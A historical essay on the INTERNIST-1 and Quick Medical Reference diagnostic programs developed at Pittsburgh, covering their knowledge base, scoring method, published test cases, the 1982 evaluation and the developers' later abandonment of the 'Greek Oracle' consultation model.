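# From INTERNIST-1 to Quick Medical Reference: Why the "Greek Oracle" Model of Computer Diagnosis Was Given Up

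## Computer diagnosis at Pittsburgh, 1971 to 1990

In 1971 a team at the University of Pittsburgh began work on INTERNIST-1, an experimental computer program for diagnosing disease in internal medicine, the branch that treats adults' internal organs without surgery. A physician typed in a patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results, and the program prompted for more information before returning one or more diagnoses. In the mid-1980s part of the team moved the program's medical facts to personal computers and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR) around them, a set of tools that physicians could consult as they saw fit. In 1990 two of the developers published a two-page editorial announcing the demise of the earlier approach, which they called the "Greek Oracle" model.

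### What diagnosis involves

In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), Randolph Miller, who worked on both programs, describes diagnosis as a process that unfolds with the illness, rather than a matching of symptoms to disease names. The clinician learns part of the patient's life story, including how things stood before the illness and what the illness has changed, and then gathers further history, physical signs, test results and images, sometimes over a long period. The physician can also use treatment as a test, by trying a remedy and watching whether the patient responds in the way characteristic of the suspected disease. Each item collected, such as a fever or a raised liver enzyme, is called a finding.

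Physicians draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Fever alone could result from infections, many cancers, blood disorders or diseases of the immune system. If the patient has also had shaking chills, the physician will usually narrow the list to infections at first. The list also affects how the physician interprets test results. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) gives the example of finding a protein from the hepatitis B virus in the blood. Many healthy people carry the virus, so the protein usually proves little. But if the patient has serious liver disease and the physician is already considering several kinds of liver inflammation, the protein may be enough to identify the cause. If the list is complete, the physician can also identify the disease by ruling out the others, without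 a dangerous or expensive test to confirm it.

All of this depends on starting from the right list. Pople cites studies which found that physicians form their first hypotheses when they know very little about the patient, and other research shows that people have a strong tendency to keep their first formulation of a problem despite contrary evidence. The list is even harder to draw up when a patient has two diseases at once, or a finding unrelated to either. Pople concluded that physicians need help when they are unsure what the list should contain, but seldom when choosing from a well-defined list.

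### Expert systems

Attempts to use computers for diagnosis date from the 1950s, according to Oxford's Faculty of History in its announcement of Andrew Lea's book *Digitizing Diagnosis*. Many early programs followed flowcharts or calculated probabilities, each within a narrow area such as abdominal pain. According to Pople, they generally did as well as experienced clinicians in those areas. But most of them assumed that the patient had exactly one disease from a fixed list, which left the physician to do the part of diagnosis that Pople thought hardest.

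Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that some researchers turned away from these methods in the early 1970s. The first expert systems appeared at that time. These programs were meant to perform as well as a human expert in a bounded field. Freiherr's *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence* (1980), a booklet for the US National Institutes of Health, describes the aim as capturing what specialists know and how they reason, so that more people can use their expertise. The programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb drawn from experience, to direct the computer to the most important parts of a problem.

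Such a system has two parts. The knowledge base holds medical facts, such as that roughly half of patients with alcoholic hepatitis have jaundice, a yellowing of the skin. The reasoning procedure determines how the program uses that fact when a physician enters "jaundice". In MYCIN, a program for infectious diseases, the rules mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do next, which caused problems when a later researcher tried to reuse them for teaching. The Pittsburgh team kept its knowledge base strictly separate, so it could later replace the reasoning procedure without losing years of medical work.

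### Myers, Pople and Miller

The medical knowledge came from Jack Myers (1914–1998), who chaired Pittsburgh's Department of Medicine from 1955 to 1970. Physicians across the country contacted him about cases they could not solve, according to Pitt Med (2003), the medical school's magazine. He spent twenty hours a week in the library and had a photographic memory. Myers, whom colleagues called "Black Jack", also examined candidates for certification in internal medicine. By his own estimate he failed two out of three, at a time when many other examiners failed fewer than one in five.

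In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gives two reasons for turning to computers when he gave up the chair. Knowledge in internal medicine had become "vastly too large for any single person to encompass". Busy practitioners also often failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. The first problem required a large memory, which a computer had. Myers was less sure that a computer could help with the second. Physicians who overlook a diagnosis in this way need a reminder, but they do not necessarily need someone else to take over the case.

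Myers knew no more about computers than the average layman. The chairman of pharmacology, Gerhard Werner, introduced him to Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the university's business school. Pople had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1968 under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He had also worked closely with Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters and other experts solve problems by having them think aloud. Pople used the same method with Myers, who went through dozens of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), published exercises in which an expert works through a hard case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. At each small step, Myers explained what the information meant and why he was considering one disease and not another. He compared the experience to psychoanalysis, and local wits nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

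Miller joined in March 1973 as a second-year medical student who had been programming since high school. He knew enough medicine and computing to explain Myers and Pople to each other, and later called himself "the glue on the project". He took a year out of medical school in 1974–75 and helped write the program through which Myers entered and revised the knowledge base. He joined the faculty in 1979 and later led the move to QMR.

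### The first design

Pople's first program for Myers reasoned from the causes of disease. It used abduction, which means working back from observed facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. Pople's 1973 paper *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* contains a small worked case. The program has five pieces of knowledge:

- An inflammatory process somewhere in the body can cause chills.
- A disease process in an organ can cause pain in the region where that organ lies.
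- An abscess is inflammatory.
- The liver lies in the right upper quadrant of the abdomen.
- A disease process in the liver can cause jaundice.

The patient has chills and pain in the right upper quadrant. The program traces each finding to an unknown process at an unknown place. It then treats the two processes as the same, on the principle that the best hypothesis explains the most findings with the fewest assumptions. The third and fourth facts supply the missing process and place, and the result is a liver abscess. The program can also reason forwards from the abscess to jaundice, which the fifth fact lists as a possible effect, so the physician should look for it.

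This works well with five facts, but it ran into trouble with realistic amounts of knowledge, because a long chain of intermediate states may separate a finding from the disease that causes it. Pople later drew a simplified network of such chains for a patient who is both jaundiced and pale. Several diseases could explain both findings, among them hemolytic anemia, in which the body destroys its own red blood cells, and cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Some of these diseases were five links away from the finding, and in a fuller network the distance could be a dozen links or more. Even the simplified network had nine separate routes between pallor and the various forms of cirrhosis alone.

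To discover that two findings shared a cause, the program had to follow the branching chains from each and look for places where they met. If every state has three possible causes, there are 243 chains of five links and more than half a million chains of twelve. Each additional finding multiplies the possibilities, so with nine routes per finding, two findings allow 81 combinations of routes and ten allow about 3.5 billion. These figures are only illustrative, but they fit Miller's recollection that running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. He adds that the search for a single unifying explanation never reached an answer when the patient had more than one disease or when some finding belonged to no disease, which is often true of difficult cases.

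Myers remembered the program as very slow and said it got stuck in "loops". He partly blamed his own explanations. To help Pople follow his reasoning, he had spelled out anatomy and physiology that a diagnostician rarely thinks about, and Pople had built it into the program. Myers's example is the position of the liver, which Pople's small case depends on.

The team gave up the design after about a year. Myers dates the new structure to 1972, while Miller remembers arriving in March 1973 just as the others were abandoning the old one. The new program linked most findings directly to diseases, gave each link a numerical weight for its strength, and skipped most of the causal steps in between. This made it fast enough to use, but as Pople saw it afterwards, the program could no longer check whether a disease had actually produced a given finding in a particular patient.

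### From INTERNIST-1 to the editorial of 1990

The new program was called DIALOG, for "diagnostic logic", until the team learned that a company's software already had that name. Pople, Myers and Miller (1975) reported in *DIALOG* that the program's knowledge base covered about half of the major diseases of internal medicine. The program ran on large shared computers, in later years mainly on one at Stanford University that the National Institutes of Health paid for. Only people with an account there could run a case themselves.

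| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Myers and Pople work on the first, causal program |
| 1972–73 | The team drops it and designs what becomes INTERNIST-1 |
| 1974 | First demonstration of INTERNIST-1 |
| 1982 | The developers publish a test of the program on 19 CPC cases |
| Mid-1980s | The project splits; Miller and Myers develop QMR for personal computers |
| 1990 | Miller and Masarie publish the "Greek Oracle" editorial |

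Miller, Pople and Myers published the 1982 test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The developers thought the program had done remarkably well for something so simple, but was not yet reliable enough for use with patients. They disagreed about what to do next. Pople wanted a program that could reason better, so he and his colleagues began a successor, CADUCEUS, to restore the causal detail and combine it with a richer classification of diseases. It needed a far more elaborate knowledge base, and the medical literature seldom recorded the course and severity of illnesses in a form that could be entered. Myers worked on it for a time, then lost patience. He told his colleagues that he had already put ten years of his own work into the existing knowledge base and did not have another "person-century"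 left in him.

QMR grew out of Miller's monthly task of printing the knowledge base for Myers, which took several hundred pages each time. Once IBM's personal computer was on the market, Miller copied the files to his own machine and wrote programs that let Myers sort and display the contents on screen. The result was in effect an electronic textbook. As personal computers became more powerful, he added diagnostic functions modelled on those of INTERNIST-1, while the knowledge base stayed in its existing form. In 1985–86 Fred Masarie, a physician who had left surgical training, became an equal partner in the programming.

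### The Greek Oracle model

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, wrote that early developers, themselves included, had adopted an overambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this had contributed to physicians' lack of interest in such programs. Edward Shortliffe, who created MYCIN, another well-known program that advised on individual patients as a specialist would, gives the clearest short definition of the model in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*. A physician turned to the program for advice, answering questions about the patient but otherwise "deferring to the dialog style and recommendations of the machine". Shortliffe agreed with Miller and Masarie that users should have more control.

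The Greek Oracle model resembles a family doctor's referral of a puzzling patient to a specialist, who asks the questions, decides on the tests and writes back with a diagnosis. The program likewise takes over the case and returns a diagnosis, while the physician mainly supplies data. Unlike a specialist, however, INTERNIST-1 could not see the patient and had only what the physician typed. The doctor could instead consult a textbook, for example to look up which liver diseases cause both jaundice and pallor. The doctor then keeps what will here be called steering, meaning the choice of which question to ask, when to ask it and what to do with the answer.

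The name "Greek Oracle" also came late, and it describes how the programs divided the work more than their builders' stated purpose. Nobody at Pittsburgh had proposed replacing the doctor. In 1982 the developers wrote that INTERNIST-1 should "aid the physician", and in Freiherr's booklet the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum predicted that it would "amplify intelligence".

They may have given the model up because it was wrong in principle, since a physician who knows the patient should not hand the case to a program, however good. Or the model may have been poorly suited to the machines and medical knowledge of the time, in which case better ones could make it workable again. Parts of this history favour the second explanation. Slow computation ended the first design, and the labour of entering knowledge by hand drove Myers away from CADUCEUS. But INTERNIST-1 had overcome both obstacles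 and returned diagnoses, and two of the people who knew it best still decided that physicians needed something else. Which explanation is right determines how much of their judgment applies to today's diagnostic consultants built on language models, whose medical knowledge nobody has to type in disease by disease.

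## How INTERNIST-1 worked and how it did on published cases

INTERNIST-1 scored every disease that could explain the patient's findings, then compared the highest-scoring one with its closest rivals. A physician with enough time could have done the arithmetic by hand. Supplying the numbers was harder and took Myers and his students years of reading.

### The knowledge base

In 1982 Miller and colleagues reported that the knowledge base covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years to build. Each disease has a profile listing the findings that physicians have reported in patients with it. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation that heavy drinkers develop, contains about 75 findings. These include symptoms, laboratory results, the patient's age and sex, a history of alcoholism, and what a pathologist may see in a sample of liver tissue.

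Volunteers, many of them medical students, did much of the reading. According to Miller, a volunteer usually spent two to four weeks on one disease and read 50 to 250 journal articles. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups of physicians had observed it in their own patients. Myers ruled out adjusting the profiles to make the program do better on particular test cases.

Every finding in a profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, indicates how strongly the finding suggests the disease. A 5 means the finding practically proves the disease, a 3 means the disease is its most common cause, and a 0 means too many diseases cause the finding for it to be a useful guide. The frequency, from 1 to 5, indicates how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, a 3 means about half the time, and a 5 means in essentially every case. The program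 needs both numbers because they can differ widely. For example, loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because many other illnesses also cause it.

A third number, the import, is assigned to each finding regardless of the disease. It runs from 1 to 5 and measures how important it is to explain the finding. In Myers's examples, a massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5 and loss of appetite has an import of 1. The developers described all three numbers as shorthand for judgment, because the medical literature seldom contained real figures.

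The knowledge base also holds about 2,600 links between diseases, such as the link from alcoholic hepatitis to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that results from liver failure and that alcoholic hepatitis can cause. About 6,500 other entries relate findings to one another. Examples are that a patient with infrequent menstrual periods must be female, and that a needle biopsy of the liver is inadvisable when the patient has very few platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding.

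### Entering the case

The physician began by typing the findings that the patient had, then the word DENY, then the findings that the patient did not have, and finally GO. Each finding had to be worded exactly as it was in the program's fixed vocabulary, so pain under the ribs on the right had to be entered as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. Myers conceded that this rigidity could make the program difficult for newcomers. A few terms included a time element, such as "acute" or "chronic", but the physician could not otherwise record when each finding had appeared.

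For each finding present, the program looked up all the diseases that could cause it and combined these into a master list. Sherman's 1981 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, describes two methods that kept this list manageable. A finding with an evoking strength of 0 could not put a disease on the list by itself, so fever alone did not add alcoholic hepatitis. And if the findings so far did not distinguish between several related diseases, the program listed only their general category, then split it up once a finding distinguished between the diseases in it.

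The program then kept four lists for each disease:

- findings that the patient had and the disease explained;
- findings that the disease would lead a physician to expect but the patient did not have;
- findings that the patient had and the disease did not explain;
- findings in the disease's profile that nobody had yet mentioned.

The first three determined the score, and the fourth supplied the program's questions.

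### Scoring a disease

The program converted the numbers in the knowledge base into points as follows.

| Value in the knowledge base | Evoking strength: finding present and explained | Frequency: expected finding absent | Import: finding present but unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

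The points rise steeply with evoking strength, so one finding with a strength of 5 outweighs seven with a strength of 2. This makes it harder for many vague symptoms to outweigh a single decisive one.

Suppose that a patient has jaundice, fever and spider angiomata, which are small, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. A liver biopsy has also shown Mallory bodies, clumps of protein inside damaged liver cells. The patient's appetite is normal. There is one more finding, with an import of 3, that does not appear in the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. The score for alcoholic hepatitis is then:

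| Finding | Value used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory bodies, present | evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Jaundice, present | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever, present | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Spider angiomata, present | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Loss of appetite, expected but absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| Another finding, present but unexplained | import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

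The penalty for a normal appetite removes 15 of the 35 points the disease had gained. Loss of appetite would have added only 1 point, because so many other illnesses also cause it.

The one other source of points was a bonus for diseases linked to one the program had already settled on. The bonus was 20 points times the frequency of the link. The link from alcoholic hepatitis to hepatic encephalopathy has a frequency of 2, so a conclusion of alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to encephalopathy's score.

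All this resembles a calculation of probability. The frequency corresponds to the probability that a patient with the disease has the finding. Pople compares the evoking strength, more loosely, to the probability that a patient with the finding has the disease. To Szolovits and Pauker the scores looked somewhat like log odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that they do not, and with logarithms the evidence from separate findings can simply be added up:

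log odds after the findings = log odds before + weight of first finding + weight of second finding + …

The sum is correct only if the findings are independent of one another and each weight measures what that finding adds to what the physician already knew. INTERNIST-1 met neither condition. An excess of the yellow pigment bilirubin produces jaundice and can also show up in the urine. The program gave alcoholic hepatitis 4 points for the jaundice and another 10 for the bilirubin in the urine, although the two findings share a cause. The evoking strengths already reflected how common each disease was, so a common disease received credit for its frequency again with every finding it explained. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that counting related findings separately led the program to favour the most common explanation too heavily.

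### Telling rivals from companions

A ranking does not show whether the second disease on the list is an alternative to the first or whether the patient has both. The team had hoped to settle this with a hierarchy of diseases, in which liver infections, for example, would be treated as alternatives to one another. But the hierarchy gave each disease only one place, and many diseases belong in several. Infectious mononucleosis is an infection of both the liver cells and the lymph nodes. The same disease can also look quite different from one patient to the next.

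The developers replaced the hierarchy with a rule based only on the patient's findings. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them explains alone. Otherwise the patient may have both. If U(A) is the set of findings that disease A leaves unexplained, then A and B compete when U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A).

For example, a patient might have jaundice, fever and a swollen knee. Disease A explains the jaundice and the fever, while disease B explains only the jaundice. Adding B to A explains no more findings, so the program treats A and B as competing diagnoses. Disease C explains the fever and the knee. A and C together explain all three findings, which neither does alone, so the patient may have both, and the program leaves C for later.

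Miller and colleagues called the rule "remarkably powerful yet simple", but granted that the resulting groups did not always resemble those a clinician would form. This is because two liver diseases that any physician would regard as alternatives count as possible companions if each explains one stray finding that the other does not. Szolovits and Pauker thought that the rule worked well for separate diseases whose findings overlapped little, and poorly for a single disease that affects several organs.

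Myers dealt with some of this by hand. Systemic lupus erythematosus, in which the immune system can attack many parts of the body, had a long profile that gave it an advantage over diseases of a single organ. He divided it into parts, so that lupus of the kidney competed with other kidney diseases and lupus of the brain with other brain diseases. A special kind of link connected the parts to the parent disease.

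### Ninety points ahead

INTERNIST-1 concluded the leading disease if that disease had no competitors left or scored at least 90 points above the nearest one. Alcoholic hepatitis, with its score of 10, would therefore be concluded if its nearest competitor had −80, while a disease with 200 points would not yet be concluded if a competitor had 150.

The absolute score is a poor guide because it depends on how much the physician has entered and on what else is wrong with the patient. Suppose the patient in the example also has heart disease, which produces a finding with an import of 4. Alcoholic hepatitis and every other liver disease that cannot explain the finding each lose 20 points, so the gaps between their scores stay the same. The developers set the required lead at 90 because it was slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that practically proves a disease.

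Sherman's thesis offers some evidence for requiring a diagnosis to have a clear lead over its rivals. Sherman rebuilt INTERNIST-1's method and that of the Present Illness Program, a diagnostic system from MIT and Tufts University that accepted a diagnosis when its score passed a fixed threshold. Both versions used the same data about birth defects and diagnosed the same 35 cases. The INTERNIST-1 method reached the correct diagnosis in 34 and no diagnosis in the other. The Present Illness Program's method was correct in 30, reached no diagnosis in four, and named a wrong one in two, including one case where it also named the right one. The difference between the programs was not statistically significant, and birth defects are a small part of medicine, but in both cases with a wrong diagnosis another disease had a very similar score, so a rule requiring a clear lead would have delayed the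 conclusion.

### Questions, conclusions and deferrals

If no disease had a sufficient lead, the program asked questions. Its strategy depended on how close the competition was.

When five or more diseases scored within 45 points of the top, the program tried to rule some out by asking about findings that nearly always accompany one of them, since a "no" would greatly lower that disease's score. With two to four diseases in that range, it asked about findings that would raise one disease's score and lower another's. When the nearest rival was 46 to 89 points behind, the program tried to confirm the leader by asking about findings with high evoking strengths that could bring its lead to the required 90 points.

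To get the cheapest and safest information first, the program exhausted the useful questions about the patient's history before it turned to the physical examination, and left expensive or dangerous laboratory procedures until last. In the example of alcoholic hepatitis, Mallory bodies contribute more than half of the positive points, but because finding them requires a biopsy, the program would have asked about them only near the end. After each small batch of answers, it rescored all the diseases and formed a new group of competitors around whichever disease now led, so it could abandon an unproductive line of questioning.

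Once the program had concluded that a disease was present, it set aside the findings that disease could explain and started again on the rest. It stopped when no remaining finding had an import above 2. Myers recalled a case in which it correctly identified eleven diseases this way. But it could not withdraw a conclusion, even if the physician later entered evidence against it.

Sometimes the program ran out of useful questions before it could reach a diagnosis. If it was already pursuing a single leading diagnosis, it relaxed its standard and accepted it. If several diseases were still in contention, it deferred the decision, listing them in order of score with a statement that it could not decide between them. It then moved on to the patient's other problems, since solving one of those might help.

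### Case 30-1969

The developers published the record of a session they ran on 15 May 1981, using a CPC from 1969. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in the abdomen, a flapping tremor of the hands, arthritis and sharp chest pain. Before the program's first question, the user had typed in 50 findings that she had and 15 that she did not, among them chronic alcoholism.

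The program temporarily set aside fifteen findings, including the chest pain and the tremor, and reported that it would choose between two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It asked about the fats in her blood, because high cholesterol would have favoured the cirrhosis and low cholesterol the hepatitis. The published case did not give a figure, so the user typed N/A. It then asked about fatty deposits in the skin and abnormally shaped red blood cells, and she had neither. It also asked two questions about kidney function, because poor kidney function would have made the next test on its list, of a substance in the urine, unreliable. That result was not available either. The program concluded that she had chronic active hepatitis, and the developers remark that it had probably almost reached this diagnosis before it asked any questions.

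After settling on hepatitis, the program concluded without further questions that the fluid in her abdomen was ascites of the kind liver disease can cause. It then considered hepatic encephalopathy, which would explain her tremor and the high level of ammonia in her blood, and which got a bonus for its link to hepatitis. The program asked whether anyone had taken a sample of her spinal fluid. Nobody had, and with no useful questions left, it concluded hepatic encephalopathy on the relaxed standard. The developers then stopped the session because it had covered all the major diagnoses, something a physician with a living patient could not have known. Otherwise the program would have gone on to look for causes of her arthritis and chest pain.

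The user in this session could do more than answer questions. The user chose the 65 findings entered at the start, which contributed most to the diagnosis. *Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) adds that when the program asked for a general class of findings, such as blood tests, the user could enter anything. Typing GO returned control to the program. The user could also decline to answer or end the session.

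The physician supplied the evidence, and the program controlled nearly everything else. It determined which problem to work on, which diseases to consider, what to ask and when the evidence was sufficient. In both published sessions, the user never suggests a disease, asks how well a different one would fit, or asks the program to explain its reasoning. Myers mentions that students often wanted to know why the program had asked a particular question. An instructor had to tell them, or they had to work it out from the knowledge base.

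Pople's annotated session shows how much this could matter. The patient was a man with fever, jaundice and failing kidneys who had been in contact with rabbits or other small mammals. The hospital's junior doctors had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals. Pople did not regard the case as especially difficult and thought most experienced physicians would have considered leptospirosis from the outset. INTERNIST-1 began with five liver diseases and disregarded the contact with animals. The liver diseases lost enough points for leptospirosis to take the lead only after the program had asked six specific questions and the user had answered "no" to all of them. A question about shaking chills and a positive blood test then confirmed the diagnosis.

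The program moved on to the liver, which it correctly connected to the same infection, and finally to the kidneys. There it considered six diseases, with leptospirosis of the kidney listed first. It asked at least twenty more questions without reaching a conclusion, and the list had changed little when the user interrupted the session.

The label "Greek Oracle", which Miller and Masarie chose later, is only partly apt. It describes how INTERNIST-1 ran the conversation better than it describes the program's answers. An oracle gives a definite answer, but INTERNIST-1 often ended with a list of diagnoses and reported that it could not choose among them.

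### The test of 1982

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series that researchers later used to test language models. These cases are hard, the published accounts are detailed enough to enter into a computer, and pathologists had usually confirmed the diagnoses. The team had already tried the program on many CPCs while developing it, so they chose test cases from 1969, a year from which they had used none. They did not change the knowledge base during the test, and they entered only the information available to the expert who discussed each case in print.

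They looked through the first 42 cases of the year and kept 19. They excluded the other 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base, which the program therefore could not name. The developers had expected to exclude about this many, because they estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three such diagnoses and coverage is 75 per cent, the chance that all three are present is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 per cent.

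The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The developers compared the program's answers with those of the discussant and the hospital clinicians who had treated the patients. A diagnosis was definitive if it was stated without reservation, and tentative if it was the first item on an unresolved list. A tentative diagnosis counted as wrong if the correct disease was lower on the list.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
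|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 per cent), the clinicians 28 (65 per cent) and the discussants 35 (81 per cent). The discussants were clearly better than the other two, but with so few cases, a difference of three diagnoses is too small to rank the program below the clinicians. The developers called the program and the clinicians "qualitatively similar".

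INTERNIST-1 named 36 diseases in all, and 69 per cent of them were correct, compared with 68 per cent for the clinicians and 73 per cent for the discussants. When the program did name a disease, it was about as reliable as the physicians, and its main weakness was how many diseases it missed. Its answers were also more tentative than theirs, with 14 of the 36 coming from unresolved lists, compared with eight of the discussants' 48.

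Of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed, the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11. The discussants were also wrong in four of the program's five definitive errors. In seven instances the program was right and the clinicians or the discussant were not. One of Myers's reasons for starting the project had been to help physicians with diagnoses that they overlook, and these seven instances are the most encouraging result for that purpose.

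The selection of cases made the program look better than it would have in general use. The developers excluded cases whose diagnoses were missing from the knowledge base, reasoning that it would be unfair to test the program on them, and noted that these diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others. This was a sensible way to test a method of reasoning, but a physician with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the disease is in the knowledge base. If the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the diagnoses and the program found 58 per cent of those, it would find a little over 40 per cent overall. Even that may be generous, since the program might well attribute the findings of a disease missing from the knowledge base to one that was included.

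### Why it made mistakes

Miller and colleagues traced the program's errors to two sources. One was the knowledge base, where a disease profile might omit a finding or give it the wrong number. Myers thought omissions were especially troublesome. If a profile omitted a finding, the program treated it as something the disease could not explain, and deducted points from the correct diagnosis whenever a patient had it. These errors could be fixed, and regular use revealed many of them.

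Other errors came from the design. The most common, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. When the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it marked every finding in that disease's profile as explained. But the profiles listed both the effects of a disease and conditions that help bring it on. In Case 17-1969, the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and low blood potassium. Low potassium can help trigger encephalopathy, so it was in the profile, and the program marked it as explained, as though the encephalopathy had caused it. A physician would have looked for the cause of the low potassium. An error of this kind could hide a second disease, because the program never went back to a finding it had marked as explained.

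The program also had no information about where organs lie. In Case 23-1969, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not determine whether the pressure came from a swollen pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of an inflamed pancreas. The team had dropped this kind of anatomical information along with the first design.

INTERNIST-1 failed twice because it ignored severity, in one case how far a patient's potassium had fallen. It failed in other cases because it had no timeline of the patient's illness. Miller later gave the example of two patients. One develops pain around the navel, then pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and within hours a fever, which is typical of appendicitis. The other has had pain in the lower right and a fever for a long time, and only later develops pain around the navel, as can happen in Crohn's disease, a chronic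 inflammation of the bowel. Once a user has entered their findings, the two patients differ only in the words "acute" and "chronic".

Finally, the program worked on one problem at a time. It could use the links between diseases only after it had diagnosed one of them, so it could not start from the possibility that trouble in the liver, kidneys and blood might have a single cause. Miller and colleagues called this "tunnel vision". Pople observed that in complex cases the program often started on a wholly inappropriate problem, because many minor findings could outweigh a few important ones. This rarely led to a wrong conclusion, but it wasted the user's time.

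Because of these faults, the developers judged the program too unreliable for clinical use and kept it as a research tool. They left the fixes for its successor, CADUCEUS.

Five years later, specialists at Tufts and MIT reached much the same judgment about all programs that match patients against disease profiles. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found that these programs often performed impressively but had weaknesses serious enough to rule out practical use in consultation. The programs could not recognise how one disease alters the appearance of another or how earlier treatment has changed the picture, and they could not show the physician how they had reached an answer. Schwartz and his co-authors considered it unreasonable to expect a physician to rely on a consultant that could not justify its conclusions. That objection would apply even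 to a program more accurate than INTERNIST-1.

### What written cases leave out

Miller and colleagues warned against using CPCs to validate a program for clinical work. One reason is that journals choose unusual, difficult cases, so a test made up of them doesn't show how often the program would suggest a serious disease to someone with a minor complaint.

A written case is also the result of much skilled work. Someone has already decided what to ask the patient, recognised the spider angiomata, ordered the tests and left out what seemed irrelevant. Blois (1980), in *Clinical Judgment and Computers*, had urged physicians to distinguish between judgment and computation, since a computer can carry out only some of the inferences that medical care involves. In the 1982 test, people had made many of the necessary judgments before the program ran, and they had to make more to translate each case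 into its vocabulary. Members of the team did this translation after others, or perhaps they themselves, had read the confirmed diagnoses to select the cases, and the paper describes no precaution to keep the two tasks separate.

The CPCs barely tested the program's questions, which took up most of a consultation. In a hospital, a physician could respond to a good question by examining the patient again or ordering a test, but in a CPC the answer was either already in the text or could not be obtained, as with the cholesterol and the spinal fluid in Case 30-1969. The developers accepted that they would need a trial with real patients to measure accuracy, cost and danger.

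The test also compared the program with physicians who worked without it. INTERNIST-1's stated purpose was to aid the physician, and it found seven diagnoses that a clinician or discussant missed, which suggests that it sometimes could have helped. But it also gave 11 wrong answers, and no physician in the study had to decide which of its answers to believe.

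## The developers' arguments for giving up the oracle

After the 1982 test, Pople set out to build a better consultant, while Miller and Myers kept the program's medical knowledge and left more of the diagnosis to the physician. Miller explained why in papers over the next 25 years.

The argument that follows comes from those papers, published between 1984 and 2010, rather than from the 1990 "Greek Oracle" editorial. Miller had a financial interest in QMR. He disclosed that the University of Pittsburgh paid him royalties on the program and that he gave most of them to charity. Masarie, his co-author, left the university in 1990, the year of the editorial, to start a company that sold QMR. Their reasons may still be good, but they were defending a choice they had already made.

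The case against the oracle has four parts:

- Physicians with a difficult case rarely lose all ability to diagnose it, so they need help with particular questions.
- The physician knows the patient, while the program has only the findings that somebody types in.
- A full consultation took too long, and few physicians could get access to the computer.
- The project's most valuable product was its knowledge base, which physicians could use without handing over the case.

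Faster and cheaper computers would resolve the complaint about time and access, but the claims about what physicians know and can do might hold no matter how good the computer was.

### From practical problems to a principle

Miller did not at first oppose consultation programs. In *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS* (1984), he wrote that the team had to correct INTERNIST-1's faults in handling time, anatomy, severity and causes before anyone could use its successor, CADUCEUS, which he expected to reach the general medical community in five to ten years. He also named four problems that developers of every program of this kind had to solve: designing an efficient way for people to use it, completing its knowledge base, giving it more complex ways of reasoning, and finding a method of validating it for clinical use. None of these was an objection to handing a case to a program.

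Two years later the team had both kinds of program. *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) described INTERNIST-1 and QMR as sources of diagnostic assistance that shared a knowledge base, which by then covered 570 diseases. Miller stated the objection in principle most plainly in a 1990 paper for a philosophy journal, subtitled "people, not machines, understand patients' problems".

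These papers presented the practical difficulties before the principle. That order is consistent with Miller having learned the principle from years of watching physicians use the programs, or with his having found it a good justification for a change that the difficulties had already forced.

### CADUCEUS

Pople thought INTERNIST-1's main fault was its method of reasoning. He wrote his 1982 critique of the program partly in response to Allen Newell, his former supervisor, who had complained that researchers in medical artificial intelligence had never clearly defined the task of diagnosis. The team intended CADUCEUS, which they also called INTERNIST-II, to correct the program's reasoning, partly by restoring the chains of cause and effect from the first design.

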